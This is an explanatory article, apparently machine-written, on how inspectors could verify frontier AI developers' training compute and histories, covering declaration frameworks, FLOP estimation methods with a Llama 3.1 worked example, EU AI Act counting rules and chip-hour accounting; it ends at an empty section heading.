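# Verifying frontier AI developers' compute and training histories through inspection and investigation

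## What inspectors would need to establish about a developer's past

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek. Its compute and training history is the record of which chips it had, what ran on them and which models came out. Governments have begun to write rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and some researchers want states to agree limits on the same basis. Whoever enforces such a rule must either investigate a company's past activities or rely on the company's own account. Inspectors have done comparable work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and much of the thinking about AI inspections draws on that work.

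### How developers make a model

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In pre-training, which usually comes first, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as example answers that show how to respond to users or which requests to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts (known as rollouts), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model.

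These steps do not follow a simple sequence, because a developer will typically abandon some training runs, restart others and branch several models off the same starting point. A training run is one continuous or resumed process that adjusts a model's weights. Developers can resume or branch runs from checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, often with whatever else the software needs to resume. A model's training history is the whole sequence of runs, data, code and intermediate models behind it.

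The work happens on AI chips, processors that do many multiplications and additions at once. A data centre houses thousands of them, connects them so that they can share one job, and supplies power and cooling. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for ninety days perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The sustained rate is well below the advertised peak because chips often wait for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves. An inspector can also count chip-hours (one chip available for one hour, busy or idle), and the same run would use 21.6 million of them.

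Developers use their chips for more than training. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload and publish the totals. In their hypothetical example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers, while 7% sits idle. Another 2% goes to customer traffic that is also used to improve models. Dean and Larsen classify rollouts as inference, which means running a model without changing its weights, but reinforcement learning requires rollouts. An inspector who counted only the jobs a company calls training would therefore underestimate the compute used to develop its models.

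All this leaves traces. Chip suppliers keep sales records, and utilities bill for the power the chips use. Job schedulers, the programs that assign work to chips, log who started what and when. There are also checkpoints, datasets, code repositories with dated changes, and the engineers who dealt with the run's crashes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues for starting with the chips because they are physical and countable, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

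### What an inspector may have to answer

Inspectors may need to establish only how much compute went into one model, or they may need to list every training run a company carried out, including the data each run used and the earlier model it started from.

Inspectors will often need to establish whether a training run crossed a compute threshold, and the answer can depend on which compute is counted. Suppose a rule applies above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer spends 7 × 10^25 on pre-training, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data with an older model. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP if the synthetic data is included, which is above the threshold, and 9 × 10^25 if it is not, which is below.

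Inspectors would normally start from a declaration, which is a developer's or state's formal statement of its chips, sites, training runs and other uses of compute. A declaration is correct if every statement in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. To check correctness, an inspector can pick an entry and look for evidence that supports or contradicts it. This method doesn't establish completeness, because a developer could describe forty training runs truthfully and omit another, leaving no entry for the inspector to check.

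Testing the company's public models would not solve the problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such tests reveal nothing about models a developer keeps to itself, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and rig the answers. Some questions are also inherently about a model's history. If a model helps with something dangerous, a regulator may want to know whether its safeguards were always weak or whether somebody removed them through further training.

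### The RAND framework

Baker and colleagues wrote their study as a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, in July 2025. It had not been formally peer reviewed, but it is probably the clearest overview of the problem. They took a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, adapted it to AI compute, and checked their findings in interviews with 18 experts.

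In their scheme a "Prover", which may be a company or a state, declares which large clusters of chips it owns and what it used them for. A "Verifier" periodically checks four claims:

- The declared uses are accurate, so the developer really did the training or other work it described and the models really came out of that work.
- The declared uses comply with the rules. An honest declaration can still describe a violation, such as a deployment that lacked a required approval.
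- The declared clusters had no other large-scale uses.
- The developer has no undeclared large clusters, whether inside known data centres or somewhere else entirely.

If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation took place, but the Verifier will never be wholly certain of any of them. A rational cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest check. Thorough scrutiny of declared runs therefore achieves little if the search for hidden sites is weak. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat might instead spread small violations across several categories, and they suggest setting a lower threshold for each check, perhaps half the overall one, as a buffer. An inspector with a narrower question, such as whether a developer did a particular piece of work, can skip or simplify some of the checks.

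They describe six "layers" for gathering the evidence, each of which could in principle be enough on its own: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start soonest. A determined state could probably get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

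The framework covers only "large-scale" compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months. This is an important limit for training histories because fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can take far less compute, so an inspector could complete all four checks and still miss it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not necessarily cover small-scale uses. They chose this scope partly because finer monitoring would intrude on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware.

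### Why the past is harder than the present

The framework assumes that declarations exist and that checks recur. A developer's earlier years come with neither.

An AI chip keeps no lasting record of what it ran. The next job overwrites its memory, and whatever survives, such as a count of hardware faults, does not identify the model being trained. Baker and colleagues describe an on-chip layer that would log traces of a chip's activity, but that is a design for the future.

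Most of the records that exist are on the company's own servers, where an administrator can delete or rewrite them, and a dishonest company has had months or years to do so carefully. Many records will also be missing for innocent reasons. One checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, so engineers delete old ones, and probably few companies have kept full logs of a failed experiment from 2023.

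Most past runs also lack a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint of the data that the developer deposits on a known date at the time of the run. An inspector could compare today's files with that fingerprint to detect any later change. Without it, the logs could have been written during the run or long afterwards.

New instruments cannot supply evidence about a developer's past. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This may work well once installed, but a device installed in 2027 holds no data about 2025, and the same is true of power sensors and network taps. Of the six layers, only those that depend on people can provide evidence about the past without preparation, since a former engineer can remember and an intelligence agency may have been watching. Inspectors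 can also rerun part of an old workload if the company kept the checkpoints, data and code.

Site visits have a similar weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously. An inspector visiting a data centre sees where the chips are that day. By then the company may have sold some, moved others and let its cloud contracts lapse.

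Evidence about a training run can also expose unrelated work. According to *Proving the Negative* in War on the Rocks, a monitor judging whether a declared run stayed below a threshold might want chip inventories, details of how the chips are connected, utilisation, network traffic and the training workload. The same cluster may have served paying customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes, so a developer or its government can have a legitimate reason to withhold the records an inspector needs.

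Investigating a developer's past does have some advantages. Nobody can change where the chips were during a run that finished last year. Suppliers, utilities and cloud firms hold their own copies of many invoices and contracts, which the developer cannot quietly edit. Records that engineers made before anyone expected an inspection also seem less likely to be staged than records made for inspectors.

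### Who might ask

A national regulator can investigate a developer's past most directly. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public, although independent outsiders have no continuing right to watch training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving outside evaluators such continuing access in American laboratories, but US regulation does not require it.

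A court usually considers one dispute, such as whether a company trained on a plaintiff's books. An auditor answers the question set in its contract, and the company being audited often pays.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, complains that writers on AI move too freely between two kinds of nuclear verification. In one, the IAEA inspects a state to make sure that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. In the other, rival states under an arms control treaty check each other's behaviour against an agreed protocol. The distinction matters for training histories because a rival state has every reason to use what it learns, so it will probably see less than an international agency would. It also cannot verify those histories alone from a distance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that states have no reliable way of knowing in detail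 what computations another state carries out, which limits what satellites and spies can achieve without cooperation.

### The position at the end of 2026

Several laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, now use training compute thresholds to single out models. Developers calculate and report that compute themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says such self-reporting does not replace outside verification, which seems clearly right when a company benefits from staying below a threshold.

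No international inspectorate for AI exists. The nearest thing to a diplomatic opening is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that it was due to meet by November. Neither the dialogue nor its accompanying incident channel has any means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) observed. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in China in November and agreed that humans must remain involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Several governments and companies back a French-led declaration on sharing information about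 serious AI incidents, but it is voluntary, so critics in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* doubt that it will work.

Auditors may gain access to the companies sooner than diplomats. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed an accord with the White House, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. But the auditor is meant to monitor model safety, which does not necessarily involve working out what a company trained in earlier years.

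Verification has been proposed much more often than it has been practised. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed plans for international AI agreements, drawing on sources that list up to a hundred policies each. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, likewise found that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

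Whoever sends the first inspectors will have to decide whether to have them search for specific hidden activity, such as an undeclared training run, or assess the developer's activity as a whole. The choice affects which records the inspectors request, how long they stay, and what they can fairly conclude if they find nothing.

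## Calculating the compute behind one training run

Any kind of inspection will at some point require a figure for the compute used to train a particular model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to calculate it. One uses the chips and how long they ran, and the other uses the size of the model and the amount of data it was trained on. Both give approximations, because software and chip design affect the exact number of operations. Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, and do not speak for the Commission.

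Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission (2025) explained how to estimate a model's training compute in guidelines issued that July.

### Starting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

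training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

The developer has to provide the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the number format and the utilisation logs. An inspector can look up the chips' peak rate in the manufacturer's datasheet. If the number of chips changed during the run, the Commission has developers calculate the compute for each period separately and add up the results.

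Utilisation is the hardest input to judge from outside. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so someone who knew every other input exactly would still have a threefold range of compute estimates.

The number format, or precision, can also cause large errors. Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the peak rate. A developer that trained at 8 bits but quoted the 16-bit peak would report about half the true figure. Some runs mix formats, and a chip's utilisation reading does not separate two jobs that share it. In such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak rate of the smallest format, which tends to overestimate the compute. Both they and the Commission count all operations equally, regardless of precision.

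The main advantage of the hardware method is that it covers everything that ran on the chips, including unusual training techniques and work repeated after a crash. This becomes a drawback if a rule excludes some of that work, since chip-hours alone do not show which technique used them. The method also misses computation on somebody else's hardware, such as when a developer buys training data generated by another company's model.

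### Starting from the model

The parameter method needs less information. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters (its weights) on every piece of text, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Running the model forwards on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

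The developer must supply the parameter count and the number of tokens the model processed, which can be far larger than the number in the dataset. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. A run that crashes and resumes from an earlier checkpoint also processes some tokens twice. An inspector who knows only the size of the dataset will miss this repeated processing.

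Several kinds of model need a different calculation, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Only those active parameters count. For example, if a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, its training compute is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who used the full parameter count would get 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is fifteen times too high and would wrongly put the run above the EU threshold.

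Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error. Generating a rollout takes about two operations per parameter per token, and a developer may discard most rollouts. If a model writes ten answers of equal length for each one it learns from, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every 6 used in training, and the simple formula counts less than a quarter of the total. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on it. They acknowledge that outsiders know little about how developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, so this could be a serious gap in compute estimates for recent models.

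Developers tend to guard model designs and dataset sizes more closely than chip counts. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, although they would make developers report both. Their preference seems sensible for checking a threshold, but an inspector reconstructing a training history will probably learn more from the parameter method, because it assigns compute to each phase of training.

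### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It is an old model by now, but Meta published enough about it to try both methods. The company's Llama team reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it was a dense model with 405 billion parameters, pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

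This matches the figure Meta gives for pre-training.

For the hardware method, Meta reported using up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Utilisation was 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, then fell to 38% when the team trained the model on very long texts. The usual figure for total chip time is about 30.8 million H100-hours, generally attributed to the model card, a summary sheet that Meta issued with the model. The Commission uses a peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second for this chip. At 40% utilisation, that gives:

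30.8 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result is about 16% higher. Part of the gap arises because the simple formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in a text. Attention takes more compute as texts get longer, and about 5% of Llama's training used texts of 131,000 tokens. When Erben and colleagues included such details, they got 4.06 × 10^25.

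That leaves a difference of about 8%. The most likely explanation is that the 40% utilisation figure covers only the periods when training ran smoothly, while the total hours may also include restarts, tests, pauses to save checkpoints and some later fine-tuning. Average utilisation of 37% over all the hours would account for the difference. Chip failures happened about every three hours but probably explain little of it, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they reduced utilisation by only about 1%. Fine-tuning also seems to have used little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate it at 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of pre-training, based on an assumed batch size because Meta did not state one. An inspector would need Meta's job logs to establish the cause of the difference.

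The 16% difference doesn't affect Llama's status under the AI Act, since both results are well above the 10^25 threshold. A difference of that size could change the status of a model close to the threshold.

### What counts as training compute

So far the example covers little besides pre-training. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and its explanatory text extends this to activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

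Erben and colleagues propose that developers count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's weights, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. In doubtful cases, computation would count if it either updates those weights itself or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Reinforcement-learning rollouts meet the second condition because the model being trained generates them.

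The Commission similarly says that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it differs on some important details.

| Activity | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Count | Not listed by name, but the general principle seems to cover them |
| Reusable synthetic data, kept private | Leave out | Count, including discarded samples |
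| Synthetic data available to the public | Leave out | Need not count |
| Distillation (training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs) | Count running the teacher, but not training it | Need not count training the teacher |
| Merged models | Count any shared base once, then add the separate training of each model | Count the training behind all the combined weights |
| Failed or discarded runs | Leave out | Need not count if they contributed only lessons for the researchers |

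The most important disagreement is probably over synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues would count none of it when the data could be used to train other models, although they acknowledge that this fits poorly with the Act's wording. They argue that such data resembles any other dataset, and that an auditor often cannot tell which text came from a model. The hypothetical developer in the previous section, whose total passed 10^26 FLOP only if synthetic data counted, would exceed that figure under the Commission's approach (assuming it kept the data private) but not under the study's.

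The Commission and Erben and colleagues also differ on how to count compute when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of existing models. If ten models each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission's rule gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model, which gives 10^25. They recognise that developers could hide compute this way but have seen no evidence that any do. The Commission's rule looks safer, because under the other default an inspector would have to notice developers hiding compute before the rule could change.

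Distillation leaves a gap under both approaches. Meta used the 405B model to improve its smaller Llama models during post-training. The smallest has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a fiftieth of the compute used to train the 405B model, and none of the larger model's compute has to be counted in the smaller one's total. Leaving it out may be reasonable for sorting models into legal categories, but an inspector tracing the smaller model's history would want to know that the larger one helped train it.

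Excluding failed experiments makes little difference to the total for some of Meta's preparatory work. To choose the size of its flagship, Meta trained small models using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each. A hundred models at the top of that range would have added less than 3% to the total. Other developers may discard much larger runs, and an inspector looking for hidden activity would have to account separately for the chip-hours those runs used.

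Both approaches allow some imprecision. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, provided the developer documents its assumptions. The two Llama results are well within 30% of each other. But a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

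Small amounts of compute can also matter a lot. Erben and colleagues examined a round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour better-rated answers, for Tülu, another 405-billion-parameter model. This training raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 but took only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training and too little to notice in a compute total.

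### Checking a declared figure

If a developer reports both estimates, an inspector can compare them. Erben and colleagues looked at 23 models in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, and found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A much larger gap suggests that the developer left something out or made a mistake.

One proposal would treat a gap of more than tenfold between two estimates of a run's compute as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold seems too lenient for deciding when to ask questions. A developer could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, report that figure under one method and 9 × 10^24 under the other, and stay well inside the limit. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small gap doesn't prove misreporting. Inspectors might reasonably ask for an explanation at a threefold gap, without assuming that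 anybody has cheated.

Erben and colleagues also propose averaging the two estimates to decide whether a model crosses the threshold. They use the geometric mean (the square root of the estimates' product) in the main text and the harmonic mean in an annex. For Llama, both means give about 4.1 × 10^25. But estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^24 have a geometric mean just below the 10^25 threshold, so the lower estimate would take the model out of scope. A regulator worried about under-reporting might prefer to use the higher estimate, or at least to investigate when the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

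The more serious problem is that the developer supplies both sets of inputs. A company that had trained a model exactly like Llama and wanted to hide how much compute it used could claim 3.5 trillion tokens and 6.5 million chip-hours. The parameter method would then give 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware method 9.3 × 10^24. Both estimates are below the EU threshold, and they are closer together than the estimates from Llama's real figures. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing estimates does not detect this kind of fraudulent reporting.

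An inspector therefore needs at least one input from a source other than the developer, and electricity use is a good candidate. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 30.8 million GPU-hours at full power would use about 22 gigawatt-hours, before cooling and other equipment. A developer that used that much electricity but claimed only 6.5 million GPU-hours would have to explain the difference. A utility's meter readings would be harder to falsify than the developer's own energy records, but they may also cover other work in the same building, which the inspector would need to separate out.

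Cloud companies are another source of evidence when a developer rents its chips, because they already record usage for billing. Investigators can multiply the rented chip-hours by the chips' peak rate and a high estimate of utilisation to get an upper limit on the training compute the customer could have used there. This works less well when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or when the developer divides a run among several suppliers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would often need help from other governments.

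Inspectors can also make a rougher estimate of compute from a model's test results, because models trained with more compute tend to predict text better. Erben and colleagues would investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. But better data, more efficient algorithms and distillation can also produce this pattern, so an outlier is little more than a reason to ask questions.

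### When the developer has to report

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large runs well in advance, and Erben and colleagues compared several points at which a developer could be said to know that a model will reach the threshold. When the developer is planning the infrastructure, three to twelve months before training, the compute estimate is very uncertain. Once training has finished, the estimate is as good as it will get, but it is too late for the regulator to prepare.

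They recommend that the developer file its first report when it commits its chips to the main run, typically between a few days and a few weeks before the run begins. By then the developer should know the cluster's size, the number format, the expected utilisation, the amount of data and the shortest and longest likely duration. They recommend a second report after training and a third when the model is final. For a model that is continually updated, with no distinct main run, they suggest that the developer give notice when it commits to a programme of training that it expects to cross the threshold.

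The early report could help anyone investigating the run later, because it is a dated prediction that the developer made before it knew how the training would turn out. If a company forecast 60 days on 16,000 chips and later claims to have used a third of that compute, the discrepancy is an obvious place for the inspector to start.

The number of such reports depends on the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change and that tens of models were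 expected to pass the existing threshold in the following months.

### Estimates by outsiders

When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders such as Epoch AI can use the same formulas with inputs from leaks, company announcements and test results. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows how uncertain these estimates can be. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. An outsider who knew only that might assume a peak rate of 300 trillion operations a second, a run of two to four months and utilisation between 20% and 60%. The estimate would then be between 8 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixfold range that includes the EU threshold.

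Better information narrows the range. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work by Sevilla and others that found estimates from the hardware and parameter methods differed by no more than a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs. That factor measures only how closely the estimates agree, and both could be wrong in the same direction if they rely on the same mistaken leak.

Probably no one outside the companies has a reliable figure for the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026. The comparison of 23 models used developers that had disclosed the information both methods require. Among the makers of the first reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, Erben and colleagues found that only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its methods or how it divided its compute. An outsider estimating a newer closed model would have to guess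 the number of active parameters, tokens and rollouts, and could well be off by much more than a factor of two. Such an estimate may be good enough to help a regulator decide which developers to question, but it would be weak evidence that a particular run exceeded a threshold.

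## Accounting for every chip-hour a developer had

Compute accounting helps inspectors check whether a developer has declared all its training runs. No document can directly show that a run did not happen, but a developer can show that its chips were busy with something else. An undeclared run still uses chip-hours, so if inspectors can verify what nearly all of the developer's chips were doing over a year, there is little room left for a large undeclared run.

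### The chip-hour balance

The accounts have to satisfy a simple equation:

available chip-hours = verified training + verified inference + other verified uses + idle time + unexplained remainder

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s for a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the company has 876 million chip-hours. Inspectors verify that 300 million chip-hours went to training, 330 million to inference and 132 million to other work, such as processing data. They also accept that chips were idle for 61 million chip-hours. That leaves 53 million chip-hours, or about 6% of the total, unexplained.

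The company's own figures will probably account for every chip-hour, because the company can assign each hour to some use. A declaration that adds up is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. An hour counts as explained only once inspectors have checked what the company says about it.

The remainder can also be negative. If the verified uses add up to more computation than the known chips could have performed, the company has either counted some work twice or used chips it did not declare.

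Even the left-hand side of the equation takes some work to calculate, because fleets grow. A company that starts the year with 60,000 H100s and adds 80,000 on 1 July has 879 million chip-hours that year. An inspector who counted 140,000 chips in December and multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year would get 1.2 billion. A dishonest company could also hide 119 million chip-hours by claiming that the new chips arrived on 1 September, so inspectors would want the supplier's delivery records as well as the company's.

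Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance for plutonium and uranium, and large plants cause problems there too. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

### Dean and Larsen's proposal

The UN Scientific Advisory Board thought in 2025 that outsiders could verify the amount and allocation of compute, either then or in the near future. In November 2026 Dean and Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, described how companies might do this. Their main aim is to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They published quickly because they consider the matter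 urgent, and they are not very confident in any given detail.

The company first builds a database of everything that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the chip-hours used, the chip type and the time window, plus other fields that depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | Who ran it | Model and data | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
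| Inference for customers | Access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training | None |
| Internal inference | Access key | Model, tokens and transcript | AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens and transcript | The workloads it monitors |

The company doesn't log transcripts whose text it has promised not to retain. One entry in Dean and Larsen's illustration is a research job that ran a training script on a web dataset and used 96,000 GB200 chip-hours. The links should let an auditor trace a training job back to the AI agent that launched it, which will matter more as agents do more of the research. But research entries have no field for the model. Anyone reconstructing a training history would also want to know which checkpoint a job started from and which it produced.

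Next, the developer converts its various chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The right conversion ratio depends on the work. An A100, the H100's predecessor, has about 32% of the H100's peak rate at 16 bits. It cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so for 8-bit training a fairer ratio might be 16%. For generating text, where chips spend much of their time reading from memory, the ratio is closer to 60%. A developer could choose ratios that understate the hours it wants to hide. Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish their ratios, and an inspector can avoid most of the problem by balancing the hours for each type of chip before converting them.

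The company then sorts its workloads, using both AI and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen count compute as "capabilities" work if it has any positive effect on what models can do, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms, data generation and the training of more capable models. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely.

The company also estimates idle compute, which covers spare chips kept ready for failures, downtime and new racks that have not started work.

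It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure made through a channel where misreporting is punishable. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They expect liability to encourage a good deal of internal checking, since a chief executive and board would want to be sure they were not signing something false. Liability would not stop executives who were determined to deceive, or staff who concealed work from their own leadership.

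Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work. The company would draw them in proportion to compute, so larger projects would be more likely to be chosen. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, 11% of compute goes to non-capabilities research. For a fleet of 100,000 H100s, that is 96 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. If the company had disguised one as safety research, 30 draws from the year's work would have roughly a 90% chance of including it. New samples every two weeks would raise that chance further.

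Sampling a disguised run only helps if someone recognises it. A company that mislabelled a project would presumably describe it misleadingly too, so an auditor would need to inspect the code and data behind the entry. It would also be better for the auditor to choose the sample, after the company can no longer change the log.

Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides this work into two checks: whether the compute that auditors can see is allocated as the company claims, and whether the company has other compute that they cannot see. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs both. Otherwise, a company could obey almost any restriction on the compute that auditors watch and break it on the rest.

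### What an error of 6% would allow

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company has limited reason to lie about its compute if it only has to report it, but a strong reason if its research is capped. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company makes a significant effort to deceive the auditors.

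The figure most naturally means that about 6% of a company's total compute might go to something other than what the company disclosed. If so, a company that reported 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, which is two-fifths more than the cap allows. The figure assumes that the extra measures are in place and work as intended. It is an estimate for a proposed system, not an error rate that auditors have measured at a real company. It also doesn't apply to years before a company started keeping such a database.

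For a slowdown, 6% might be tolerable, since the other 94% of compute would still follow the plan. It is much less comforting to an inspector looking for one undeclared run. In the 100,000-chip example, the remainder is 52.56 million chip-hours, and at 40% utilisation the compute is:

52.56 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Such a run would use more than seven times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 1.7 times the chip-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer could complete it in 90 days on 24,000 chips.

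At 60% utilisation, the same chip-hours would give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and training at 8 bits could roughly double that. An inspector who wants an upper limit on what a developer could have hidden should use the high values.

How large a remainder inspectors can tolerate depends on the size of the fleet and the size of the run they need to rule out:

tolerable share = chip-hours needed for the run ÷ chip-hours available

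For H100s at 40% utilisation over one year, the limits are roughly as follows.

| Size of fleet | To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP | To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | below 8% | below 80% |
| 100,000 chips | below 0.8% | below 8% |
| 1,000,000 chips | below 0.08% | below 0.8% |

If 6% of chip-hours remain unaccounted for, inspectors could rule out a 10^25 FLOP training run only at a developer with fewer than about 13,400 H100s, or a 10^26 FLOP run at one with fewer than about 134,000. The method therefore works worst on the biggest developers, whose activities are likely to matter most. Raising the threshold makes the accounting easier, but only because it exempts larger runs from the rule.

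More frequent reports don't help much by themselves. The 100,000-chip fleet has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. A developer that hid 6% of them would have 2 million, too few for a 10^25 FLOP run, but hiding the same share in four reports would give it enough. Inspectors should keep a running total of unexplained chip-hours, because deliberate omissions add up across reports while honest mistakes tend to cancel out.

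They can also look at where and when the unexplained hours fall. Large training runs generally need thousands of well-connected chips at the same time. If the missing 53 million hours are short gaps spread over dozens of sites, they are much less useful for such a run than three unexplained months at one building. Scattered hours are therefore less suspicious, but they are not harmless, because reinforcement-learning rollouts need less communication between chips and could fill some of the gaps.

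### Where the balance can go wrong

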